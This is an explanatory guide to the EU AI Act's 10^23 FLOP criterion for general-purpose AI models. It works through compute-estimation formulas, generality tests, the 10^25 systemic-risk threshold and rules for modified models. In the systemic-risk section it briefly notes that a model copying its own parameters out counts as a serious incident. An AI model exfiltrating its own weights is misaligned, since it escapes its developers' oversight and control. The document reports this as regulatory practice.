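# The EU's 10^23 FLOP criterion for general-purpose AI models

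## What the criterion says and what follows for a developer

The Artificial Intelligence Act (Regulation (EU) 2024/1689), the European Union's general law on AI, entered into force on 1 August 2024 and applies directly in every member state. Most of it concerns AI systems, the finished products that people use. Chapter V concerns general-purpose AI models, such as the large language models on which companies build chatbots and coding assistants. Anyone who places such a model on the EU market takes on duties, so a developer first has to know whether its model counts as general-purpose.

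On 18 July 2025 the European Commission, the EU's executive body, published its *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models*. The indicative criterion for a general-purpose model is that its training compute is greater than 10^23 FLOP and it can generate language (as text or audio), images from text, or video from text. The Commission counts computer code as text and speech as audio.

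### The technical terms

A FLOP is one floating-point operation, a single arithmetic step such as multiplying two decimal numbers. The criterion uses FLOP as a total count, not a speed, but the similar abbreviation FLOPS often means operations per second, and writers mix the two up. A machine that performed a million billion operations per second would need a little over three years to perform 10^23 (a one followed by 23 zeros), and a thousand such machines working together would need about 28 hours.

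For the 10^23 test, training compute is all the arithmetic that contributes directly to updating a model's parameters, the adjustable numbers inside it. A language model learns from text split into tokens, which are roughly word fragments. During training, the model predicts the next token in a passage, and the training software compares the prediction with the real text and shifts the parameters slightly to reduce the error. This repeats across billions or trillions of tokens. Training compute is typically proportional to the number of parameters multiplied by the number of training examples, so a small model trained on a lot of text can use as much compute as a larger model trained on less.

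### From the legal definition to a number

The 10^23 figure does not appear in the Act. Article 3(63) defines a general-purpose AI model by what it can do. The model must display "significant generality", be able to competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, and be something developers can integrate into a variety of downstream systems or applications. The definition expressly includes models trained on large amounts of data "using self-supervision at scale", which means training in which the correct answers come from the data itself, as in next-token prediction. The definition applies however the provider brings the model to market.

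The definition also excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they are placed on the market. A laboratory that has trained a language model with 10^24 FLOP and is still only experimenting with it does not yet have a general-purpose AI model in the legal sense. The exclusion ends when the model is first supplied on the EU market in the course of a commercial activity, which can include a free release. It can also end without a release. The Commission gives the example of a company that runs a model in an internal process essential to a product or service it provides to others. It is less clear whether the exclusion ends when a university group posts its model for other researchers. The Commission lists uploading to a public repository as an example of placing on the market, but supply has to be commercial, and the Commission asks for a case-by-case assessment.

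"Significant generality" is hard to measure. The Commission acknowledges in the guidelines that Article 3(63) gives developers no specific criteria to apply to their own models, and it considers a full list of qualifying capabilities and tasks unworkable because general-purpose models vary so much. Many companies, some of them small, have to make this assessment, so the Commission wanted conditions that are "simple to check". Developers usually know, or can estimate, how much compute a training run used.

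For the number itself the Commission started from the recitals, the explanatory paragraphs that precede the articles of an EU law. Under recital 98, models with at least a billion parameters, trained with a large amount of data using self-supervision at scale, should count as displaying significant generality. That gives a figure for size but none for data. Training compute combines the two in one quantity, and the Commission puts 10^23 FLOP at roughly what developers typically spend on training a one-billion-parameter model on a large amount of data. (The consultation paper had proposed 10^22, according to Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), a law firm's comparison of the two texts.)

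The second half of the criterion, on what the model generates, builds on recital 99, which gives large generative models as a typical example of a general-purpose model because they can produce text, audio, images or video flexibly enough to serve many tasks. The Commission ranks these kinds of output, or modalities, and puts language first because a model can use it to communicate, store knowledge and reason, which allows a wider range of abilities than any other modality. Image and video generators usually have a narrower range, but the Commission includes those that work from text because they can produce so many different visual outputs. A model that predicts the weather does not meet this half of the criterion, however much compute went into it.

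### How much legal weight the criterion has

The guidelines set out the Commission's interpretation of the Act and do not bind providers. Only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively. But the Commission alone enforces Chapter V, and it has announced that it will base its enforcement on its own interpretation. Disagreeing with the criterion is not itself illegal, but a developer who does so should expect to have to defend that position, possibly in court.

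Staying below 10^23 FLOP therefore does not guarantee that a developer is exempt. The duties apply to models that meet the definition in Article 3(63), and the Commission accepts that some models below the threshold may be general enough to meet it, while some above may be too narrow.

The final guidelines also soften the wording. In Orrick's comparison, the consultation paper treated compute and modality as creating a rebuttable presumption, meaning that the model would count as general-purpose unless someone showed otherwise. The final text uses "an indicative criterion" instead. A Commission spokesperson quoted in The Stack's *Not sure if you've developed a general purpose AI model or not* likewise described models above the threshold as "indicatively considered general purpose AI". However, the guidelines' passage on companies that modify other people's models still refers to 10^23 as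 the threshold at which the Commission presumes a model to be general-purpose. "Indicative" is the better guide because it is the word in the criterion itself and fits the exceptions that follow.

### What a provider has to do

The duties fall on the provider, meaning the person or body that develops the model, or has it developed, and places it on the EU market under its own name or trademark. It does not matter whether the provider charges for the model or where the provider is located. The 2026 amendments to the Act did not change the rule on location, as the consolidated text in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows. If a company uploads its model to a repository that someone else hosts, the company, not the host, is the provider.

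The European Commission lists five duties in its online questions and answers on the guidelines. Three of them do not apply to a model under a free and open-source licence, unless the model is also classed as having systemic risk. The Act presumes systemic risk above 10^25 FLOP, using a broader count of compute.

| Duty | What it involves | Qualifying open-source model |
|---|---|---|
| Technical documentation, Article 53(1)(a) | Architecture, training process, data, computing resources and energy consumption, for the AI Office on request | Falls away |
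| Information for companies building on the model, Article 53(1)(b) | Intended tasks, integration requirements, input and output formats, training data | Falls away |
| Copyright policy, Article 53(1)(c) | A policy to comply with EU copyright law, including rightsholders' opt-outs | Remains |
| Public summary of training content, Article 53(1)(d) | A sufficiently detailed summary on a Commission template | Remains |
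| EU representative, Article 54 | For providers outside the EU, before the model reaches the EU market | Falls away |

The AI Office, in the second column, is the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models. It receives the technical documentation only if it asks. The provider has to make the information for downstream companies available without waiting for a request, since a company that builds, say, a recruitment tool on someone else's model needs to know the model's limits to meet its own obligations under the Act. Providers have to keep both sets of documents up to date for as long as the model is in use. A new version from the same provider, built on the same large training run, counts as the same model, so the provider updates the existing documents instead of writing new ones. One copyright policy can cover all of a provider's models.

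Developers of open-source models are exempt from the documentation requirements because publishing a model's parameters and architecture already gives outsiders much of what the documentation would contain. The requirements on training data and copyright still apply because publication does not show what the developer trained the model on, or whether the developer respected copyright in doing so.

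"Open-source" also has a stricter meaning here than in much of the industry's marketing. The licence must let anyone obtain, use, modify and redistribute the model, and the provider must publish the parameters, the architecture and information on usage. A model does not qualify if its licence limits it to research or requires a separate agreement once a product passes a certain number of monthly users. It also does not qualify if the provider charges for access or offers it only on the provider's own advertising-funded website. The provider may offer optional paid support, and the licence may include proportionate safety restrictions on uses that would pose a significant risk to public safety, security or fundamental rights.

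Providers can show that they comply by signing the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary document with specific measures for each duty. The Commission then focuses on whether they follow it. A provider that does not sign has to explain to the AI Office how its own measures meet the Act, and may receive more requests for information.

### Dates and first enforcement

The duties have applied since 2 August 2025, but the Commission gained the power to enforce them only on 2 August 2026, as Stan reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (2026). It can now demand information, evaluate models, require corrective measures including a recall from the market, and impose fines of up to 3% of global annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

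Providers of models placed on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply. The Commission applies this deadline throughout a model's lifecycle, so in its view an update by the same provider does not bring the deadline forward. These providers do not have to retrain their models or make them unlearn data where that is impossible for past actions, where information about the training data is missing, or where recovering it would be a disproportionate burden. They must disclose and justify such gaps in the copyright policy and the training summary.

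The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, three weeks after the powers began, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model providers. Mätzler reads the requests as a sign that the Office expects companies to have already checked the criteria, drafted the documents, appointed a representative, and either signed the Code or found another way to comply. The Office has also opened a complaint tool, a whistleblower tool and a reporting channel for downstream providers.

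Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, confirmed to the news outlet Euractiv that some developers of the most advanced models had to describe their security, their use of outside evaluators and their monitoring after release (*L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, 26 August). A second set of questions, about copyright, went to more than 30 companies that had not published the training-data summary or had not answered earlier informal enquiries. A company that ignores a formal request can expect a second one, and after that a fine.

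For a developer whose model is not far above 10^23 FLOP, the copyright questions are the ones to study, because they concern duties that apply to every provider of general-purpose models, including open-source providers. The more forceful public statements were aimed at frontier laboratories. On 1 September, Virkkunen said the Commission was ready to take every step needed to make companies meet their obligations, as Boursorama reported in *IA : après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations* (2026). Ten days later, asked about incidents involving OpenAI's agents, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier pointed out that the Commission can restrict, withdraw or recall models in extreme cases, as Cornelißen reported in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (2026).

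### Whether anything changed in 2026

The Commission reserved the right to amend or withdraw the guidelines as technology and the market develop, so it is worth checking that the figure is still current. In April 2026, the Commission's questions and answers still gave 10^23 FLOP, and its overview page, *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models*, mentioned no revision. At the start of May, its download page, *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025), carried only the version of 18 July 2025.

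Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026), a law firm's note from the end of July, has caused some confusion by giving two dates for the guidelines, 18 July 2026 and 28 April 2026. It gives the threshold as "currently" 10^23 FLOP, which agrees with the Commission's pages. The first date looks like a slip for 18 July 2025. The second matches no version on the Commission's download page, and the rule described under it is the 2025 one. Neither date is good evidence of a new edition.

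The Digital Omnibus on AI (Regulation (EU) 2026/1744) amended the Act itself. It appeared in the EU's Official Journal on 24 July 2026 and took effect three days later (Cuatrecasas, *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, 2026). Its best-known effect is to postpone the rules for high-risk AI systems, in areas such as recruitment or medical devices, to December 2027 and August 2028. This delay gives model providers no extra time. *Digital Omnibus on AI*, an independent online guide to the amendments, lists eleven changes and concludes that the legislators rolled back nothing already in force. The duties of model providers had been in force for almost a year by then.

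The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) does not change the definition in Article 3(63). It now allows providers of AI models to process sensitive personal data where this is strictly necessary to detect and correct certain harmful biases. It also removes the Commission's power to approve a code of practice through an implementing act, which would have given the code general validity across the EU, so the paragraph of the 2025 guidelines describing that route is out of date. Providers can still rely on a code that the AI Office and the member states' AI Board have assessed as adequate.

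## How to test a model against the criterion

A developer can test a model in three steps: estimate its training compute, check what it generates, and assess whether it is general. The first two steps determine whether the model meets the indicative criterion. The third can change that result either way, because the duties depend on the legal definition, not the criterion. The Commission gives examples for the third step but no formula.

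### Estimating the compute

The annex to the European Commission's guidelines sets out two methods. One starts from the hardware:

C = N × L × H × U

C is the training compute in FLOP. N is the number of chips, usually graphics processing units (GPUs), and L is how long they ran, in seconds. H is the peak speed of one chip in FLOP per second. U is utilisation, the average share of that peak speed the chips reached. A developer that mixed several types of chip uses an average for H, weighted by the number of each type. If the number of chips changed during training, the developer applies the formula to each period separately and adds the results.

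The Commission works through eight models in the annex without naming them. Model H is a language model with a billion parameters, and its documentation reports 370,000 GPU-hours on H100 chips. GPU-hours already combine N and L, so multiplying by 3,600 gives 1.33 × 10^9 GPU-seconds. The peak speed of an H100 is 989 trillion operations per second, and the Commission assumes 50% utilisation:

1.33 × 10^9 × 9.89 × 10^14 × 0.5 ≈ 6.6 × 10^23 FLOP

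The Commission gives 6.5 × 10^23, a difference of rounding. Either figure is more than six times the threshold.

The other method starts from the model's design. In training, each forward pass produces a prediction, and each backward pass works out how every parameter should change. The developer multiplies the number of passes by the operations in one full pass, forward and backward together. For large dense language models built on the transformer, the usual architecture for such models, there is a shortcut:

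C ≈ 6 × P × D

P is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. "Dense" means that every parameter takes part in processing every token. The 6 is the approximate number of operations per parameter per token: a multiplication and an addition on the forward pass, and about twice as many operations on the backward pass. Model A in the annex has 3.8 billion parameters, and its developer trained it on 3.3 trillion tokens:

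6 × 3.8 × 10^9 × 3.3 × 10^12 ≈ 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP

Model A is therefore below the threshold, although it has almost four times as many parameters as Model H.

The Commission counts a dense transformer as "large" if it has significantly more parameters than one twelfth of the tokens in its input context, the stretch of text it handles at once. Almost every language model meets this definition as written, since a twelfth of a 128,000-token context is under 11,000 and even tiny language models have millions of parameters. *Scaling laws for neural language models* (Kaplan et al., 2020), which the Commission cites for the formula, instead compares the context with the width of the model's layers, typically a few thousand. A developer who trains a small model on very long passages should therefore add the operations that grow with context length, because 6 × P × D leaves them out.

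Under either method, only compute that directly contributes to parameter updates counts towards 10^23. This includes the provider's own fine-tuning, which changes the parameters, but not evaluation of the finished model, so the total on a cluster's monthly bill may be too high. Compute used to generate synthetic data is included only in the wider count for the 10^25 threshold.

### A model close to the line

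Suppose a company trains a dense language model with 7 billion parameters on 2 trillion tokens. The shortcut gives 6 × 7 × 10^9 × 2 × 10^12 = 8.4 × 10^22 FLOP, which is 16% below the threshold.

The European Commission accepts any method of estimation if, in the provider's best judgement, the result is accurate to within 30% of the reported figure. For this model, 30% either way gives a range from 5.9 × 10^22 to 1.09 × 10^23, so the true figure could be above or below 10^23. The same is true of any estimate between about 7.7 × 10^22 and 1.4 × 10^23. Model A's estimate is just below that range, since adding 30% brings it only to 9.8 × 10^22.

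The Commission does not explain what to do when the range includes the threshold. The sensible reading is that the best estimate decides. The margin allows for honest imprecision, especially in estimates made before training ends, so a provider whose best estimate is 1.2 × 10^23 cannot subtract 30% to bring the model below the threshold. A developer that has finished training should be able to estimate compute to well within 30%, because it knows the number of parameters and can read the number of tokens from its logs.

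If the same company trains the model on another 0.5 trillion tokens, that adds 2.1 × 10^22 FLOP and brings the total to 1.05 × 10^23, just above the threshold. The new compute is added to the original total because further training by the same provider does not create a new model. Different rules apply if another company does the extra training. A model can therefore meet the criterion months after it first went on sale. Light fine-tuning will rarely cause this. A billion tokens would add 4.2 × 10^19 FLOP, about 0.05% of the original total.

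### Mistakes that change the answer

People often confuse FLOP with FLOP per second, even in the research literature. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (2026) reproduces the criterion with the unit spelled out as "floating point operations per second". Reaching that speed would require about 100 million H100s running at peak, so no model would qualify. The same passage also presents the criterion as a definition covering "any model" above the figure, which omits the exceptions. The hardware formula does include a speed, H, but multiplying it by a time in seconds gives a total.

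Another mistake is to leave out utilisation. This doubles the result for Model H without changing the conclusion, but it matters more for Model B in the annex, an image generator whose result is close to the threshold. Its developer used 200,000 GPU-hours on A100 chips, for which the Commission takes a peak speed of 300 trillion operations per second. That gives 2.2 × 10^23 FLOP at full speed and 1.08 × 10^23 at the assumed 50% utilisation. At 46%, the result would fall just below the threshold. The Commission assumed 50% for both models, so a developer close to the threshold should use its own measured figure. It should also check how that figure is defined, because many monitoring tools report "GPU utilisation" as the share of time a chip was doing any work, and a chip that is busy all day can still run at well under half its peak speed.

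The peak speed also has to match the number format used in training. The Commission counts every operation equally, whatever its precision. An H100's peak is 989 trillion operations per second with 16-bit numbers and roughly twice that with 8-bit numbers. A developer that trained in 8-bit but used the 16-bit speed could report about half the real total.

Repeated data counts every time the model trains on it. The developer of Model G in the annex had only 61 billion tokens of text but trained the model on them 164 times, which makes about 10 trillion training tokens. Since the model has 2.6 billion parameters, its training compute was roughly 1.5 × 10^23 FLOP. Counting the text only once would give less than 10^21 FLOP and wrongly place the model below the threshold.

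The shortcut also fails for mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters to process each token. Suppose a model has 30 billion parameters, uses 3 billion of them for each token, and is trained on 5 trillion tokens. Counting all 30 billion gives 9 × 10^23 FLOP, while counting only the active parameters gives 9 × 10^22. The lower figure is much closer to the actual compute, but the developer should confirm it by counting the operations in a full pass, including those that choose which parameters to use.

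In *Training Compute Thresholds*, an expert study for the Commission's Joint Research Centre, Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025) list complex architectures among the unsolved difficulties of estimating compute and see a need for standardised methods. They also suggest verifying a declared figure by checking whether the hardware-based and design-based estimates agree. Developers can check their own figures the same way. If the two estimates differ by a factor of two, the likely causes are utilisation, number format or inactive parameters.

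### Checking the outputs

A model trained with more than 10^23 FLOP meets the criterion if it can generate language, images from text, or video from text. The type of input matters less than the type of output, so a model that generates written answers to questions about photographs qualifies. A model that only scores documents for relevance does not qualify, and neither does one that converts spoken instructions into the movements of a robot arm.

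According to the law firm Freshfields, the Commission views the ability to generate language as a strong indicator that a model is general-purpose, because a model can use language to communicate and reason. That rationale fits a chatbot, which composes its own text, much better than a text-to-speech model, which pronounces words somebody else wrote and may do no reasoning with them. Both produce language, so the output test doesn't distinguish them, and a developer can only do so by looking at what the model can do.

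The Commission is less consistent about images. The criterion covers generating images from text, yet in its examples the Commission treats a model that sharpens existing images as meeting it, simply because the model "can generate images". If an image model takes no text prompts, it is therefore safer for the developer to go on to assess the model's generality than to rely on that fact alone to stay outside the criterion.

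### Asking whether the model is in fact general

The European Commission's *General FAQ* describes the criterion as "not an absolute rule". A model that meets it can still be too narrow to count as general-purpose. The guidelines give examples of specialised models, each trained with 10^24 FLOP, ten times the threshold, so compute does not distinguish them.

| What the developer trained the model to do | Output that counts | Meets the criterion? |
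|---|---|---|
| Transcribe speech | Text | Yes |
| Read text aloud | Speech | Yes |
| Increase the resolution of images | Images | Yes |
| Fill in damaged or missing parts of images | Images | Yes |
| Generate music from prompts that include lyrics | Speech, as sung lyrics | Yes |
| Generate sound effects | Speech, of low quality | Yes |
| Play chess or video games | None | No |
| Model weather or physical systems | None | No |

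None of these models is general-purpose if it can competently perform only a narrow set of tasks. For the chess and weather models, this confirms the criterion's indication that they are not general-purpose. For the other six, it would override the criterion, and the developer has to be able to show that the model is narrow.

Under the Commission's test, the exception depends on what the model can competently do, which may be more than its developer intended. *Taking the EU AI Act to Practice*, a guide by the law firm Bird & Bird, leaves out this distinction when it says that transcription and image-repair models do not count because of their narrow purpose. A company might build a transcription product by further training a general language model on recordings. If the resulting model can still summarise, translate and answer questions, the product's single purpose would be a weak argument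 for the exception. Terms of use that permit only transcription would not help much either, because they don't change what the model can do.

Bird & Bird also place more weight on the lyrics in the music example than the Commission does. They treat the user's having to supply the words as part of what makes the model narrow. The Commission says only that generating music from such prompts is a narrow set of tasks. On either account, a model that writes its own lyrics on any subject falls outside the example, and its developer would have to argue separately that it is narrow.

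The sound-effects model can produce speech, but the content does not stay consistent over even a brief conversation. The Commission still treats the model as meeting the output test, and considers this weakness only when assessing which tasks the model performs competently. A developer can therefore use poor results outside a model's speciality as evidence that the model is narrow, even if it can produce some kind of answer to many kinds of request.

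The Commission also describes a language model trained with 10^24 FLOP on a broad range of text from the internet and other sources. It concludes that this model is likely general-purpose, and it treats the breadth of the training data as further evidence of generality. This example fits most chatbots and coding assistants above the threshold, and their developers have little to gain from looking for an exception.

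### General models that do not meet the criterion

The opposite exception covers a model that is general enough for the legal definition but does not meet the criterion. It may fall short on compute, outputs or both.

The European Commission gives no example of a model that falls below the threshold but still counts as general-purpose. Its only example below the threshold is a language model trained with 10^22 FLOP that also cannot perform a wide range of tasks. A developer with a capable small model therefore has to judge for itself whether the model is general-purpose. The Commission may take benchmarks, meaning standard tests of a model's abilities, into account in future, but it has not set any for this purpose. The developer can still test the model on unrelated tasks, such as translation, programming, summarising and answering factual questions.

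Recital 98 gives a reason to take this exception seriously because it refers to models with at least a billion parameters trained on a large amount of data. Model A seems to fit that description even though its compute is only 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP. The invented 7-billion-parameter model fits it too. If its developer trained it on broad web text and it handles a wide range of tasks well, the company would be unwise to rely on being 16% below the threshold. The capability tests would then matter more than a more precise compute estimate.

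A model can also exceed the compute threshold without producing any of the listed outputs. ESM3, a model for designing proteins, took 10^24 FLOP to train, according to *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (2026). The paper argues that ESM3 is general-purpose all the same, and that the Commission could even designate it as posing systemic risk. The Commission's reasons for singling out language do not carry over easily to amino acids, even though scientists write protein sequences as strings of letters that one could call text. Anyone arguing that ESM3 is general-purpose therefore has to rely on the exception for general models outside the criterion. The paper stresses that ESM3 is at the frontier of protein design. This is evidence of its capability, but a model can be the best in the world at one family of tasks and still be narrow, as the Commission's chess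 example implies. A stronger argument would need to show that the tasks ESM3 performs within biology are numerous and distinct enough to make it general-purpose.

### What to record

The European Commission expects providers to document how they estimated compute, including their assumptions and the uncertainties. A provider of a general-purpose model usually needs the figure anyway, because the technical documentation includes computational resources. A developer that concludes its model is not general-purpose has no duty to prepare that documentation, so it needs to keep a separate note of its reasoning. A note written at the time would answer the kind of formal request that Mätzler describes better than a reconstruction from memory two years later.

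A useful note for the 7-billion-parameter model would start with the exact parameter count, the number of training tokens including repeats, and the logs that support both. It would then give the result of 8.4 × 10^22 FLOP, explain why the dense-model formula applies, and include a second estimate from GPU-hours and measured utilisation. Bills and usage records from a cloud company are good supporting evidence because they come from a third party. Erben and colleagues point out that compute providers can potentially verify usage without access to proprietary information. The note should also list any GPU time the developer left out and explain why.

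The part on generality needs as much care as the arithmetic, and should describe the model's outputs, training data, and performance on tasks outside its intended use. A developer claiming that a model is narrow should keep records of the tasks it failed as well as those it did well, because the failures support that claim. A company that advertises a model as an assistant for any task will struggle to convince the AI Office that the model can only transcribe.

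Anyone citing the guidelines in such a note should give section headings as well as paragraph numbers. In one published copy of the July 2025 text, the cross-reference for the meaning of training compute points to paragraph 115, but the explanation is in paragraph 118. Section 2.1 covers the criterion and its exceptions, Annex A.1 covers what to count, and Annex A.2 gives the formulas and the 30% margin. Readers can check the paragraph numbers against the official version on the European Commission's download page.

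The note should also include a running total of training compute, so that whoever plans the next training run can see how many more tokens the model can be trained on before the estimate passes 10^23 FLOP. For the 7-billion-parameter model, that is about 0.38 trillion tokens.

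## How 10^23 relates to the 10^25 systemic-risk threshold and to modified models

The guidelines use the 10^23 FLOP criterion to help decide whether a model is general-purpose. The AI Act itself sets a threshold a hundred times higher, 10^25 FLOP, to help decide whether a general-purpose model is among the most advanced. If it is, it counts as having systemic risk and its provider takes on further duties. Article 51, which contains the higher threshold, applies only to general-purpose models, so it does not cover a model that took 2 × 10^25 FLOP to train but can only forecast the weather.

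Under the Act, systemic risk comes from "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The risk must also be able to spread at scale and have a significant impact on the EU market, either through the model's reach or through harm to things like public health, security or fundamental rights.

| | 10^23 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Legal source | Commission guidelines, section 2.1 | Article 51(2) of the Act |
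| Effect | Indicates that a model with the listed outputs is general-purpose | Creates a legal presumption that a general-purpose model has high-impact capabilities |
| How it can change | The Commission issues new guidelines | The Commission adopts a delegated act, which Parliament or the Council can block |
| Compute counted | Operations that directly contribute to parameter updates | Cumulative training compute, including some generation of synthetic data |
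| Duty to notify | None | Within two weeks of meeting the threshold, or of knowing that the model will meet it |
| Duties that follow | Documentation, copyright policy, training summary, EU representative | The same, without the open-source exemptions, plus evaluation, risk mitigation, incident reporting and cybersecurity |

### Why "indicative" matters

The lower test began as a rebuttable presumption, like the higher one, rather than an indicative criterion. The AI Office's April 2025 draft, *Targeted consultation in preparation of the Commission guidelines*, also presumed that a text or image model below 10^22 FLOP was outside the rules.

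Whether a threshold creates a presumption matters most when the evidence is mixed, because a presumption decides an unclear case against whoever is trying to rebut it. For the 10^25 threshold, the European Commission states that the provider bears the burden of producing evidence, but it says nothing similar about 10^23. Suppose a transcription model trained with 10^24 FLOP is passable at summarising and poor at everything else. Its developer would have had to disprove generality under the draft guidelines. The final wording treats compute as one piece of evidence, and the Commission should have to show that the model meets Article 3(63) before it imposes a fine. Even the draft probably could not have shifted the burden of proof in court, because the guidelines are not binding.

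In practice the gap is narrower, because the developer holds most of the evidence and the AI Office can demand it. The final guidelines still use the word "presumed" in their section on modified models, but this is weak support for bringing the presumption back, because the sentence is about how to calculate a different threshold.

The change also removed the presumption that favoured small developers below the threshold. The AI Office had given a model that only writes code, trained with 10^23 FLOP, as an example of one that could fall outside the rules, but the final guidelines omit it. Developers can still argue that such a model is narrow, but they can no longer cite this example.

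### Notifying the Commission and contesting the presumption

Providers have to estimate cumulative compute before the main training run starts, because that is when they allocate the hardware. If the estimate is above 10^25 FLOP, the two-week notification period begins then rather than when training ends. If it is below, the provider keeps monitoring the model's compute throughout its life, including after release. The notification gives the compute figure to two significant digits and explains how the provider calculated it.

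The provider can contest the classification in the same notification. It may argue that the model lacks high-impact capabilities, using actual or forecast benchmark results, and the Commission strongly advises adding details such as architecture, training data and expected tool use. The arguments must meet the demanding standard of "manifestly" calling the presumption into question. A provider may also accept that the model has these capabilities but argue that it presents no systemic risk for some other reason. Safety measures do not count as such a reason, because the Commission treats them as a way of managing the risk, which the duties already require.

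The duties still apply while a provider contests the classification. If the Commission rejects the provider's arguments, the duties will have applied since the model met the condition. Before rejecting the arguments, the Commission must send the provider a draft decision and hear its reply. If the Commission accepts the arguments, the duties end when it informs the provider. If the facts behind the decision change substantially, the provider must notify the Commission again, and the Commission can then reverse the decision.

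The Commission can also designate a model below 10^25 FLOP if its capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of the most advanced models, based on the criteria in Annex XIII of the Act. It can do so on its own initiative or after an alert from the scientific panel of independent experts. The duties start when the provider learns of the decision, and the provider can ask for a reassessment after six months if it has new reasons. Designation still requires a general-purpose model, so the Commission could designate ESM3, the protein-design model, only if it counts as general-purpose.

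The provider of a model with systemic risk must evaluate the model, including through adversarial testing (deliberate attempts to make it behave dangerously). The provider must also assess and reduce systemic risks, protect the model and its hardware, and report serious incidents. The AI Office counts serious cybersecurity breaches as incidents, including the theft of a model's parameters or a model copying its own parameters out. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reported that in November 2026 the Commission was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents.

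Following the Code of Practice does not create a presumption of compliance. Only harmonised standards, the EU's officially recognised technical standards, would do that. As of October 2026, the Commission had not requested any such standards for general-purpose models, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a research note that its staff keep up to date.

### Whether the 10^25 figure has changed

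The level of capability that counts as "most advanced" rises as models improve, and the Commission states that it is not fixed. The 10^25 FLOP threshold in Article 51(2) stays the same until the Commission adopts a delegated act, although the Commission accepts in its FAQ that it must adjust the threshold when technology requires it. A provider whose model has just passed 10^25 therefore still has to notify the Commission, but its case for an exception should get stronger as the most advanced models improve. The Commission takes into account how far a model exceeds the threshold.

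No amendment to the 10^25 threshold, and no formal proposal for one, had come to light by early December 2026. The Digital Omnibus, published as the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), gave the Commission several new powers to adopt delegated acts on high-risk systems, machinery, and the codes that describe what conformity-assessment bodies may inspect. The power to change the compute threshold is older and comes from Article 51(3). Anyone who needs to confirm the threshold at a later date should check the current consolidated text of Article 51 and any delegated acts.

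### One model, two counts

Suppose a company trains a dense language model with 70 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens. The shortcut for dense models gives:

6 × 70 × 10^9 × 15 × 10^12 = 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP

This is 63 times the lower threshold and 63% of the higher one. Now suppose that some of the training text was synthetic. The company had an existing model of the same size write 30 trillion tokens, kept the best 3 trillion for training and never published any of them. Generating text needs only the forward pass, at roughly two operations per parameter per token. That figure is a common approximation, not one from the guidelines, and it leaves out the extra operations that long contexts require:

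2 × 70 × 10^9 × 30 × 10^12 = 4.2 × 10^24 FLOP

The cumulative total is 1.05 × 10^25 FLOP, so the Act presumes the model has high-impact capabilities and the company has to notify the Commission. The count for the 10^23 test is still 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP.

The 27 trillion discarded tokens count because the company had to generate them to find the 3 trillion it kept. If it had counted only those 3 trillion, the synthetic data would have added 4.2 × 10^23 FLOP and the total would have been 6.7 × 10^24. Publicly accessible synthetic data does not count, because developers may be unable to tell it apart from other public text. Evaluations, failed experiments and the training of reward models, which score another model's answers during training, do not count either. If the company starts from existing parameters or merges several models, the compute that produced those parameters counts.

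A total only 5% above the threshold is well within the 30% margin the Commission allows for estimates. A company in this position should measure the compute used in its generation runs instead of relying on the approximation, and do so early, because the notification may be due before training starts.

Distillation, in which a smaller model learns from the outputs of a larger one, can produce a capable model with a low compute count. Suppose a model with 8 billion parameters learns from 2 trillion unpublished tokens written by a 70-billion-parameter model. Training the smaller model takes 9.6 × 10^22 FLOP, just below the 10^23 threshold. Generating the text adds about 2.8 × 10^23 FLOP to the cumulative count, which is relevant only to the 10^25 threshold. Neither figure includes the compute used to train the larger model.

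The smaller model is not necessarily exempt. *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025), a law-firm blog post, interprets the guidelines as treating smaller variants as general-purpose if the larger model they came from met the test. The guidelines support this when one provider makes both models, because they treat everything a provider develops from one large training run as the same model, and they mention distillation in that passage. But the annex seems to give a distilled model its own compute count, so the question is unresolved. If the law firm is right, a small version of a model with systemic risk could also inherit the heavier duties, which matters to any frontier laboratory that releases small open models.

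### When someone else modifies the model

The Commission considers a downstream modifier, such as a company that fine-tunes another developer's model, to be a provider only if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The indicative criterion is that the modification uses more than a third of the original model's training compute.

Training a dense model with 8 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes 7.2 × 10^23 FLOP, so the threshold for a modifier is a third of that, or 2.4 × 10^23 FLOP. A software company that fine-tunes the whole model on 50 billion tokens of medical text uses 2.4 × 10^21 FLOP, or 1% of the threshold. It would need more than 5 trillion tokens to become a provider. The number of parameters cancels out, so a company doing ordinary fine-tuning of a dense model becomes a provider if it uses more than a third as many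 tokens as the original developer.

When the modifier cannot be expected to know the original compute and has no way to estimate it, the Commission instead uses a third of 10^25 FLOP for an original model with systemic risk and a third of 10^23 FLOP for any other. For the medical company, the second figure would lower the limit from 5 trillion tokens to about 0.7 trillion, so it would benefit from asking the original developer for the compute figure or estimating it from published parameter and token counts. When a customer fine-tunes a model through the developer's own online service, it may be unclear which of them is the modifier. The Commission decides this case by case and considers control over the parameters an important factor.

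If the original model has systemic risk, the one-third threshold for modifications is based on its cumulative compute. For the 70-billion-parameter model above, the threshold is 3.5 × 10^24 FLOP. It would be 2.1 × 10^24 FLOP if the company had published its synthetic data and stayed below 10^25.

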